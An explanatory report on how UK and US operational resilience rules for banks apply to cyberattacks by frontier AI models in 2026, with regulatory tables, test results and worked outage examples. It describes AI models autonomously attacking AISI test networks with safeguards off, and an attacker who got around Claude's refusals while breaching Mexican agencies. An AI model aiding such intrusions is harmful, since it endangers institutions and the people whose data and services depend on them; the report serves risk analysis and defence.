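# Frontier AI cyber risk under UK and US operational resilience rules

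## Operational resilience rules and the cyber risk from frontier AI

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand, recover from and learn from disruption to its services. UK and US regulators require it, in some form, of banks, insurers, payment systems, exchanges and clearing houses, and of some providers of essential services outside finance. Disruption can come from a flood, a failed software update, the collapse of a supplier or a cyberattack. Cyberattacks became a more pressing worry during 2026 because frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) became able to find and exploit flaws in computer systems with little human help. Authorities in both countries have responded mainly by explaining how existing duties apply to such attacks, and have written few new duties.

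### What the rules are for

A solvent bank that cannot process payments for three days still does serious harm. Wages arrive late, house purchases fall through, and other banks waiting for the money may run short themselves. Operational resilience rules aim to limit that harm, and the UK's set out the method most explicitly. A firm identifies its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the firm or the financial system. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable disruption, which always includes a time limit. It must then show that it can stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank might decide that customers can go without outgoing payments for one day at most, and would then need evidence that it could rebuild the payment system from clean backups in less than a day. US regulators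 pursue similar aims through separate continuity, recovery and incident-reporting duties that lack a shared vocabulary.

Capital rules, by contrast, make a bank fund itself partly with its owners' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Banks hold some capital against operational losses, which would help cover the costs of an attack but could not restore a corrupted ledger.

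Ordinary cybersecurity rules are more similar to resilience rules. They require safeguards such as multi-factor login, encryption and limits on access, mostly to keep intruders out and data private, whereas resilience rules are based on the assumption that some intrusions will succeed. In practice the two overlap. For example, New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, also requires plans for keeping the business running and recovering from incidents.

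Operational resilience rules bind the potential victim of a cyberattack, such as a bank, while rules on AI developers bind the company that trains and releases a model. A bank has the same duty whatever tool the attacker used, and it cannot excuse a breach of that duty by saying the tool's maker was careless. Bank supervisors cannot use resilience rules to make OpenAI or Anthropic hold back a model because criminals might misuse it. An AI company is relevant under these rules only as a third party, meaning an outside supplier on which a firm depends. UK regulators gain direct powers over such a supplier if HM Treasury designates it a critical third party, one whose failure could threaten UK financial stability.

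### The ladder of legal force

Authorities address firms through instruments of very different weight, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a firm actually has to do.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament, Congress or a state legislature | Binds everyone within its scope | UK Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 |
| Binding rule | A regulator, using powers from a statute | Binds regulated firms; a breach can lead to penalties | 23 NYCRR Part 500 |
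| Supervisory guidance | A regulator | Not binding itself; examiners use it to judge whether a firm meets a rule | New York's letters to firms on frontier AI |
| Joint statement | Several authorities together | Not binding; gives a shared reading of existing duties | UK statement of 15 May 2026 on frontier AI |
| Speech | One official | None; hints at what supervisors will look for next | A central banker's conference address |

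Much of what authorities have published on frontier AI has relatively little legal force. For instance, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury meant their May statement to "clarify and reinforce" their message, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*.

Ignoring guidance is still risky, because binding rules often use broad words such as "adequate" or "timely", and supervisors interpret those words in the light of current guidance. Suppose a rule requires timely remediation, which means removing a vulnerability or the danger it poses by updating the software (patching), changing a setting or isolating the system, and guidance states that "timely" now means days for the worst flaws. A firm that takes two months commits no offence by departing from the guidance, but an examiner may well conclude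 that it broke the rule. A 2021 rule from US federal bank regulators states that guidance lacks the force of law and that they do not bring enforcement actions for departures from it alone. Cases that do end in a penalty often end in a consent order, a US settlement in which a firm accepts penalties or corrective duties set by a regulator, and which binds only the firm that signs it.

Statements from international bodies on frontier AI do not legally bind UK or US firms, though the national authorities that sit on those bodies may carry the points into their own guidance. One example is the letter on frontier AI that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, sent to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which FStech reported in *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*.

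### How frontier AI changes the threat

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can exploit. Once somebody finds one, the software's maker has to write a patch, and each user has to install it before an attacker turns the flaw into a working attack. Banks have good reasons for patching slowly. They have to test each patch against their own systems and then find a time when taking a service down will disrupt few customers.

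Frontier models help attackers work faster. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned that newer models were "shrinking the window between vulnerability discovery and exploitation", as ABA Banking Journal reported in *‘Five Eyes’ nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026). The models also find flaws for defenders, who then have to patch them. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. For a bank, each patch is also a change that can go wrong and stop payments, just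 as an intruder can. Faster patching therefore lowers the risk of intrusion but raises the risk of an outage from a botched update.

Attacks have also become cheaper and require less skill. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), collects much of the evidence. It cites an estimate that a full chain of attack steps costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and perhaps as little as $50 to $100 with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It also draws on Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic classed 33% of the actors as medium or high risk in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. The rise is consistent with attacks becoming easier, but the study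 covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so a change in which accounts it catches would also change these percentages.

In one case the paper describes, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of data relating to as many as 195 million people. The attacker relied on Claude Code and GPT-4.1, commercial tools that predate Mythos, to turn reconnaissance data from hundreds of servers into attack plans, work that would normally occupy a team of analysts. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. A human still directed the campaign, several of the break-ins used manual methods, and patching, changing credentials and dividing up the networks could have dealt with many of the weaknesses.

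Defenders can buy the same tools as attackers, but whether this balances the two sides is unsettled. The BIS bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (2026) describes costs as asymmetric and possibly in attackers' favour, and says the medium-term balance depends on who has access to the best models, computing power and economic incentives. The basic reason for the asymmetry is old: an attacker needs only one working route, while a defender has to close all of them without breaking anything.

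Shared technology makes this a problem for the financial system as well as for each firm. Thousands of firms run the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components, so a single flaw can expose many of them on the same day. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) identifies the larger "blast radius" of breaches as the critical concern for stability. A bank may set its impact tolerance on the assumption that customers can go elsewhere for a day, but a flaw it shares with other banks can make that assumption false. On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee linked AI to deeper interconnections "through common technologies and providers" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

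Firms that depend on AI suppliers can also lose access to a model because of government action. In 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic to temporarily cut off foreign users from two of its strongest models. Crisanto and colleagues call this kind of exposure "sovereign access risk". A British bank that had built its defences around either model would have lost access to it through no fault of its own or of its supplier's engineers.

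### What the models can do in tests

The most detailed public test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that evaluates frontier models. Its staff build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps without human help.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, and that the task takes human professionals about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the advance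 was not limited to one company.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder test network, Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. It had to take control of the research domain by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in its place.

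| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

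The biggest limit on applying this result to a bank is that nobody was defending the network. Zero Energy had no security operations centre and no human or AI incident response, whereas a large bank has staff watching its systems around the clock, and they would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

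A router misconfiguration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, which gave them a better start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI described this as a position of assumed compromise. This weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside, but it matters less for resilience planning, which has to allow for an attacker who already has a foothold.

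AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. They come closer to showing what an attacker could do with an equally capable open-weight model, since anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Crisanto and colleagues cite AISI's July estimate that leading open models trail the closed frontier by roughly four to seven months. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own risk framework. If AISI's estimated lag holds, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

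A second evaluator, Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### What attackers are doing

Real attacks so far look much less exotic. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are software made for authorised security testing that lets an AI model run an attack step by step. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers pair these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little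 to run at scale. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

The agency said that none of the weaknesses was new and that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The remedy for a forgotten access key is still to delete it, but a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

The post gives no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because attackers can do more with old weaknesses before they make much use of new ones. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the ESRB, the EU's systemic risk board, also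 acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, but finds the evidence on discovery of serious vulnerabilities broadly consistent. Laboratory results therefore show more capability than recorded incidents do, and a firm that prepares only for the incidents seen in autumn 2026 is assuming that this gap will last. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

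### How authorities have responded

Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of financial authorities in several jurisdictions and found them converging. Authorities are reinforcing their existing frameworks for cyber risk and operational resilience, and adjusting what supervisors expect under them, rather than creating separate cyber regimes for AI. The paper says they emphasise accelerated patching, stronger response and recovery, and governance that supports timely decisions. In a bank, governance involves questions such as who may take a payment service offline overnight to install an urgent fix, and whether that person can be reached.

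On this view, frontier AI leaves the foundations of cyber resilience in place, but firms have to carry out established practice faster and more intensively. This fits the NCSC's account of real attacks well. It fits Zero Energy less well, because the models there got through a network that already followed many of the standard practices. The paper came out before that test, and it represents its authors' views, not those of the BIS.

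The main events of 2026 ran as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it | Blockport |
| 15 May | The Bank of England, FCA and Treasury issue their joint statement | Infosecurity Magazine |
| June | Five Eyes agency heads warn that organisations have months to prepare | ABA Banking Journal |
| 20 July | The BIS publishes its bulletin on frontier AI and cyber risk | *A Mythos moment?* |
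| 3 September | OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a "Critical" cyber rating | Mathrubhumi |
| September | The Financial Stability Institute publishes its comparison of policy responses | Crisanto and colleagues |
| 3 November | The NCSC's chief warns of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents | Martin |
| 17 November | OpenAI publishes its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated "Critical" | Thesis9 |
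| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | Martin |
| 26 November | The Financial Policy Committee calls cyber and operational risk a more prominent threat to stability | Bank of England |
| 1 December | AISI reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy | AI Security Institute |

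## The UK operational resilience rules, applied to an AI-driven attack

The UK's resilience rules for finance predate any AI model that could run a cyberattack by itself. Two regulators wrote most of them: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets. They consulted in December 2019, finalised the rules in March 2021 and brought them into force on 31 March 2022. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their impact tolerances, as the PRA explained in its supervisory statement SS1/21. Since then, a bank that could not keep a service within tolerance during a severe but plausible attack has been in breach, even if it has never been attacked.

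### Who the rules cover

The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* is a chapter of its Handbook, which marks binding rules with an R after the paragraph number and guidance with a G. The FCA's March 2026 review of firms' compliance, *Operational resilience* (2026), lists the firms covered, including banks, building societies, larger insurers, investment exchanges, payment and electronic money institutions, and the bigger or more complex investment firms. Most small advisers and brokers fall outside the chapter, as does any firm with its registered office abroad. The chapter therefore covers a New York bank's UK-incorporated subsidiary but not its London branch.

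The *Operational Resilience* part of the PRA Rulebook applies to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, and a parallel part applies to insurers. Parent companies of banking groups must also assess services across the group, which matters if an intruder enters through an overseas subsidiary.

The Bank of England itself supervises clearing houses, securities depositories and payment systems, and has issued separate supervisory statements for them, plus a chapter in its code of practice for payment systems. The method is the same as for firms, but the standard is higher. Under the PRA's *PS6/21*, firms have to cope with "severe" but plausible scenarios and market infrastructures with "extreme" ones. Less than a year before the 2025 deadline, the Bank warned that many infrastructures still had considerable work to do, as The Stack reported.

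For a bank that answers to both the FCA and the PRA, the main duties line up like this.

| Duty | FCA rule (SYSC) | PRA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identify important business services | 15A.2.1R | 2.1 |
| Set an impact tolerance for each | 15A.2.5R | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Be able to stay within it in a severe but plausible disruption | 15A.2.9R | 2.5 |
| Map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service | 15A.4.1R | 4.1 |
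| Test against scenarios | 15A.5.3R and 5.4R | 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Keep a written self-assessment | 15A.6.1R | 6.1 |
| Have the board approve it | 15A.7.1R | 7.3 |

### Services and tolerances

An important business service is something the firm provides to people outside it. Payroll and human resources do not qualify on their own, but the firm has to map and test them wherever an important service depends on them. A whole business line, such as mortgages, does not qualify either. The FCA expects firms to treat each service separately, so "retail banking" is too broad and "outgoing retail payments" is about right. To decide which services are important, a firm considers how many clients use each one, how urgently they need it and whether they could get it elsewhere.

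One service can have two tolerances because the FCA and the PRA consider different harms. The FCA considers when disruption would cause intolerable harm to clients or put the financial system at risk. The PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements* concern the firm's own safety and soundness and, for systemically important banks, the stability of the UK financial system. In SS1/21, the PRA gives the example of a custodian, a firm that holds securities for asset managers. The custodian judges that its customers start to suffer after six hours of disruption and that its own soundness is at risk after eight. It may concentrate on the six-hour limit if it can show that it considered the PRA's objectives and tested with the eight-hour limit in mind.

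The tolerance marks the first point at which disruption would pose such a risk. A firm can find this point by imagining an outage and lengthening it until the harm becomes too great. The firm sets the tolerance as a time limit and adds other measures where relevant. The tolerance must also hold at peak times. In SS1/21 the PRA tells firms to disregard the cause and probability of the disruption and how often it might recur.

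The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set a further tolerance for payments, which the Bank describes as completing them by the end of their intended value date, the day the money is due. If a bank with a 24-hour tolerance of its own loses its payment system at noon on Monday and restores it at noon on Tuesday, it meets its own tolerance but misses the committee's for payments due on Monday.

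### Mapping, testing and the board's record

Mapping means documenting everything a service needs to run, including what suppliers provide. The FCA requires enough detail for the firm to identify and remedy vulnerabilities. Besides software flaws, these include a single irreplaceable engineer and, according to the PRA, complicated business models. A firm remains responsible if a supplier's failure pushes it past its tolerance.

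For scenario testing, the PRA wants firms to assume the disruption has happened and test their response and recovery, so a penetration test that finds no weaknesses does not meet the duty. The FCA's suggested scenarios include corrupted or deleted data, the loss of a critical supplier and disruption at other firms. Firms can test on paper, in a simulation or on live systems. They should also test some scenarios that they expect to fail, because the board has to judge whether each failure is acceptable and explain its reasoning to supervisors. After every test or real disruption, the FCA requires firms to review the lessons and make the improvements that the review shows are necessary.

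The firm's self-assessment must cover its services and tolerances, the assumptions behind its scenarios, the vulnerabilities that threaten its tolerances, and what it plans to do about each vulnerability, with deadlines and the reasons for them. The board approves the document and reviews it regularly. PRA supervisors review the tolerances, test results and remediation timelines, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. Firms must keep every version for at least six years and give it to the FCA on request. After an AI-driven attack, an examiner could therefore read what the board knew about such attacks in, say, the summer of 2026, and which remediation work it decided to postpone.

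### Whether the rules can cover AI without naming it

The argument for leaving AI out of the rules starts with the assumption behind the PRA's approach, that disruptions will happen from time to time and stop firms from providing services. A customer who cannot pay the rent is in the same position whether a flood, a botched update or an AI agent took the payment system down. A tolerance based on the customer's position therefore does not need to list causes or be updated when a new one appears.

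This argument works for the tolerance itself but less well for the duty to stay within it, because that duty covers only "severe but plausible" disruption, and what is plausible depends on what attackers can do. SYSC 15A does not define the phrase. In SS1/21 the PRA suggests that firms look at past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries. On that basis, an attack in which one person uses a commercial model to get into several large organisations has been plausible since the break-ins at Mexican government agencies.

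It is less clear how the rules apply to the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy runs, which used a test network that nobody was defending. A bank would still struggle to dismiss them, because past incidents are only a suggested source of scenarios and the PRA also expects testing plans to take account of changes in the firm's environment. The FCA warned in its March 2026 review that scenarios which once seemed implausible "may now be more likely". The Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

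In 2022, the FCA's scenarios already included a severe cyberattack that corrupts data. Frontier AI changes the details. An intruder may go from initial access to administrator privileges in hours. One flaw in a shared component may bring down several of a bank's services at once, along with the supplier or rival bank that its workaround relies on. The attacker also has the resources to attack again.

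Firms therefore have to change their test scenarios. The FCA's explicit triggers for a new test are internal, such as a material change to the firm's business or improvements made after an earlier test, and don't include a change in attackers. But the firm also has to test regularly, keep its testing plan up to date and choose circumstances relevant to its "risk profile", and a bank's risk profile changes when attacks on it become cheaper.

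Similarly, a new AI model does not by itself trigger a review of the bank's mapping, which must be reviewed at least once a year. The map must still be good enough to identify vulnerabilities. If its finest detail is "payments platform, hosted by a cloud supplier", the bank cannot use it to determine whether a flaw found this morning in an open-source library affects payments.

Most impact tolerances can stay as they are, because a stronger attacker does not make a missed rent payment any worse for the customer. But a tolerance that assumes customers can go elsewhere should be shorter if one attack could shut several banks at once. The FCA requires firms to review their tolerances when their market changes materially, and at least once a year. Given how quickly the models improved during 2026, a year is a long time between reviews.

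Impact tolerances apply to each disruption separately, which leaves a gap. Suppose a bank has a 24-hour tolerance and attackers take its payments down three times in a week, for 20 hours each. Every outage falls within the limit, but customers lose 60 hours of service. A bank that did nothing between attacks would breach its duty to learn and improve after each disruption, but not its tolerance.

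In SS1/21, the PRA also accepts that "rapid technological change" may prevent a firm from staying within a tolerance, because resilience takes time to improve. The binding rule has no such exception, and the PRA expects such a firm to have a remediation plan with appropriate timing. A bank could have relied on this passage fairly comfortably in April 2026, but doing so in December, after months of public warnings, would be much less convincing unless the bank could show steady progress against a dated plan.

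The PRA does not require firms to stay within tolerance in circumstances that are beyond severe, or implausible, and it recognises that some firms could not do so without power or telecommunications. The FCA concedes that many firms would find a severe cyberattack a complex challenge, but neither statement exempts cyberattacks as a class.

### A worked example: the 32-hour outage

In this invented example, a bank has set a 24-hour impact tolerance for retail payments. An attacker using an AI agent gains administrator access, corrupts the payment ledger and stops the service. Staff take 2 hours to recognise the attack, 10 hours to contain it and 20 hours to rebuild the system from clean copies. Payments resume after 32 hours, 8 hours over the tolerance.

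| Stage | Hours | Running total | Duty engaged | What the bank must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | Effective systems and processes (15A.3.1R) | Monitor for corrupted data as well as for failed machines |
| Containment | 10 | 12 | Mapping (15A.4.1R) | Know in advance which systems to isolate, and who may order it |
| Clean rebuild | 20 | 32 | Staying within tolerance (15A.2.9R), testing (15A.5.3R) | Prepare clean copies and a separate place to rebuild, then rehearse |

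The bank would save the most time by starting to rebuild while other staff are still containing the intrusion. It can do this if it has a separate environment that the attacker cannot reach. Rebuilding there could start at hour 2 and finish at hour 22, with 2 hours to spare. Better detection alone would not be enough, because the outage would last 30 hours even if staff noticed the attack instantly. Better containment alone would work only if staff isolated the attacker within 2 hours, since detection and rebuilding already take 22.

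That plan depends on a clean backup, but the attacker may have been inside the bank's systems for weeks before payments stopped, and the most recent backups may contain the attacker's changes. If investigators find 10 hours after payments stopped that the chosen copy is tainted, a 20-hour rebuild starts again and ends at hour 30. The bank therefore has to test whether it can find a clean copy quickly, as well as whether it can install one.

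The bank cannot solve the problem by raising its tolerance to 36 hours, because a slow rebuild is no evidence that customers can wait longer.

If the 32 hours came from a test, the bank would have to record the weakness in its self-assessment, set out its remedies with justified dates and put the document to its board. It would already be in breach if the scenario counts as severe but plausible, because the deadline for being able to stay within tolerance has passed. If the 32 hours came from a real attack, the FCA would also expect the bank to report the missed tolerance, and the bank would have to give customers clear and timely information throughout. Any penalty would depend on more than the length of the outage.

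### The same bank with 600 vulnerabilities

Suppose a scan with a frontier model finds 600 serious software vulnerabilities in the invented bank's systems. The bank can test and install 40 fixes a day, so the last vulnerability stays open for 15 days.

Neither SYSC 15A nor the PRA's rules set a number of days for patching. The FCA requires a firm to remedy vulnerabilities "as appropriate" and to justify how long it takes to fix those that threaten its tolerances. In SS1/21, the PRA adds that the speed of remediation should match the potential impact of a disruption and will be a focus for supervisors. Fifteen days could therefore be acceptable for a flaw in an internal room-booking system but unjustifiable for one that gives direct access to the payment ledger.

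If the bank's map shows that 90 of the 600 flaws affect systems behind retail payments, the bank can fix those 90 first and finish them on the third day. While the other 510 wait, it can isolate exposed machines or switch off features. Without a usable map, the bank has to go by each flaw's severity score, which describes the software in general and ignores where the bank uses it. Some of the 90 might then wait until the final day.

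A steady flow of vulnerabilities is harder to handle than a single batch. If 600 arrive every week, the bank fixes 280 and falls another 320 behind. After four weeks it has 1,280 open vulnerabilities, or 32 days of work. By then, the board needs to see the bank's limited capacity to fix things identified as a vulnerability in the self-assessment. The remedy is more engineers, more automated testing or fewer old systems. Firms described a similar problem to the FCA in a review published in September 2026, saying that discovery was accelerating faster than their ability to respond.

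Making the 86 fixes a day needed to keep pace would also raise the risk of a botched update. The PRA expects firms that change their operations more often to run scenario tests more often. Each day a payment flaw stays unfixed is another day on which somebody could use it to cause the 32-hour outage.

### What regulators saw at better-prepared firms

The Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), which it published with the PRA and the FCA on 20 October 2025, describes how supervisors had seen firms respond to and recover from severe cyberattacks. The observations come mostly from large and complex firms, and the paper creates no new duties. It has carried more weight since May 2026, when the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued their first joint statement on frontier AI and told firms to read and consider the paper.

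According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the regulators found that firms increasingly regard severe cyberattacks as plausible. The most mature firms measure their tolerances not only by time but also by the value and volume of transactions, the critical activities affected and the users who depend on them. Many can restore data from immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete, and rebuild critical applications and core infrastructure. Some maintain a segregated facility that an intruder in the main network is very unlikely to reach, and many test switching to a third site or a stand-in service. When an important service depends on a supplier, the most mature firms make sure the supplier is as resilient as they are, or look for another way to stay within tolerance.

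The extra measures make a large difference for the invented bank. Suppose it makes 50,000 payments an hour on an ordinary day and 150,000 an hour on the busiest payday of the month, and it sets a limit of 1.2 million on the backlog it can tolerate. An outage would reach that limit after 24 hours on an ordinary day, in line with the existing tolerance, but after only 8 hours on payday. If the bank measured only time, it would believe it had 16 hours left when the backlog had already reached the limit.

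Measures of volume also count partial service. In SS1/21 the PRA allows a tolerance of the form "no less than a certain percentage of normal capacity for a certain time". If the bank's limit is 24 hours below 40% of normal volume, a stand-in service that carries half of all payments from hour 12 keeps it within tolerance, even though the main system is down until hour 32. But half of all payments by number may be a small share by value. If the stand-in handles card-sized transfers but not house purchases, the bank can meet its volume tolerance while home buyers are unable to complete. This is a good reason to measure both volume and value, and for supervisors to examine how a firm chose its measures, since a firm could avoid recording a breach by choosing a convenient percentage.

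Boards can use the paper to question management. FIN's *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* (2025) lists some points for discussion: how much assurance the board has that services can stay within tolerance, whether the firm has calibrated its cyber scenarios correctly, and whether it has a clear plan for rebuilding systems and data. The invented bank could answer the last question only after timing a rebuild.

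### When fast recovery is unsafe

The consultancy Protiviti argues that institutions should aim for a rapid but safe recovery, and that mandated recovery times may harm the institution, its customers and the financial sector if they ignore feasibility. It points out that the Bank acknowledged, after its first cyber stress test, that trying to recover by the end of the value date could sometimes damage financial stability more than missing that deadline.

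Suppose the invented bank spends 8 of its 20 rebuild hours checking that the restored ledger is accurate and that the attacker has left no way back in. Managers may be tempted to skip these checks because payments would then resume at hour 24, nominally meeting the deadline. But the bank may then pay the wrong people, or return control of the system to an attacker who still holds an administrator's credentials. AI makes this worse because a model can plant and test several ways back in during the time a person would need for one.

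The regulators anticipated much of this. In its guidance, the FCA advises firms generally not to stay within a tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients or the financial system, and it allows them to resume a degraded service when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The PRA goes further in SS1/21, stating that a service that runs but lacks sufficient integrity is not within its tolerance. By that standard, the bank that skipped its checks was outside its tolerance anyway. The PRA also says that a tolerance should not force a firm to act inappropriately during a disruption.

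The objection is therefore weak as a criticism of the rules' text but stronger as a criticism of how people behave under them. Staff know how much time has passed, but they cannot be certain that a ledger is clean. The duty to be able to recover in time is a binding rule, while the FCA's warning against unsafe recovery is guidance. An executive at hour 23 who expects to explain a missed tolerance to the regulator has a motive to believe reports that the ledger is clean.

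The safety exception does not excuse poor preparation. The rule requires the firm to be *able* to stay within its tolerance, while the guidance covers whether it should do so during a particular disruption. If the invented bank stays closed until hour 32 because its checks take that long, it has made the right decision during the attack. But it has also shown that it could not recover safely in 24 hours, so it still has to shorten the rebuild.

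The Financial Policy Committee expects firms to plan, prepare and test for cases where completing payments on the due date is impossible or undesirable. For the invented bank, that means deciding beforehand who can keep payments suspended after hour 24, what evidence about the ledger that person needs, and which urgent payments could go through another route.

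## The UK regulators' statement and guidance on frontier AI in 2026

Under the FCA and PRA rules, each firm has to work out for itself what faster and cheaper attacks mean for its services. In 2026 the UK authorities gave firms some help with this in three documents. None creates a binding rule, but they differ in status, which could matter to a firm that has to defend its conduct after an attack.

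| Document | Published by | Status | Open to formal comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on frontier AI, 15 May 2026 | Bank of England, FCA, HM Treasury | Restates existing messages, according to its footnote | No |
| Effective practices on AI and cyber risk, 19 November 2026 | Bank of England, PRA, FCA | Non-binding, and outside the regulators' formal expectations | No |
| Draft guidance on cyber risk and resilience management, 19 November 2026 | Bank of England, PRA, FCA | Would become supervisory guidance once final | Until 26 February 2027 |

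### The joint statement of 15 May

In the text on the FCA's website, the authorities began by saying that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. That was a generous assessment in May. A month earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Hopkins (2026), in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, a note for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, stated the claim more narrowly, writing that the models outdo people at certain cyber-related tasks. The broad claim became easier to defend in December, after both Astra models had solved the much harder Zero Energy network in every completed run.

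From this the authorities concluded that firms "need to take action", and they listed steps in five areas.

On governance and strategy, the authorities want boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI risks well enough to set direction and oversee the staff who manage those risks. A firm could show this with minutes that record a real discussion and a budget that changed as a result. The authorities single out end-of-life systems and those that vendors no longer support. If an attacker's model finds a flaw in one of these systems, the vendor will probably never patch it, so the firm has to isolate the system or replace it, which can take years. Firms should also consider whether they have appropriate insurance, although insurance can cover the losses from an outage but can't restore payments. *Busy Week for AI*, a client note from the law firm Cooley, includes board-level ownership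 of the risk among its main takeaways.

The statement's most demanding passage is on vulnerabilities, which firms should be able to sort, prioritise and fix more quickly, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. To show that it can do this, a firm needs to know how many serious vulnerabilities remain unfixed, which services each one affects and how long fixes take, and those times should be falling. The authorities do not specify a number of days, so a bank that has cut its average from 30 days to 20 cannot tell from the statement whether 20 is fast enough.

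The authorities expect firms to identify, monitor and manage the third-party applications, code libraries and services built into their networks, including open-source software, for which a firm often has no contract and no supplier to call. In practice, firms need an inventory that lists individual components. Many organisations had no such inventory in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging library included in thousands of commercial products. Those organisations spent days finding out where they used it. The authorities also want firms to be ready to fix flaws that third parties find "at scale", as when a large software company ships hundreds of fixes in one update.

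Protection covers access management, network security and data protection, and aims to shrink the attack surface, meaning all the points where an intruder could try to get in or move further. A firm could show that accounts have only the access their users need, and that somebody who takes over a branch computer cannot reach the payment ledger from it. The authorities also say firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks.

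The regulators briefly advise firms to be able to respond and recover quickly, and to read and consider the October 2025 practices on rebuilding after a severe attack. A timed restoration from clean backups would be good evidence that a firm can recover quickly.

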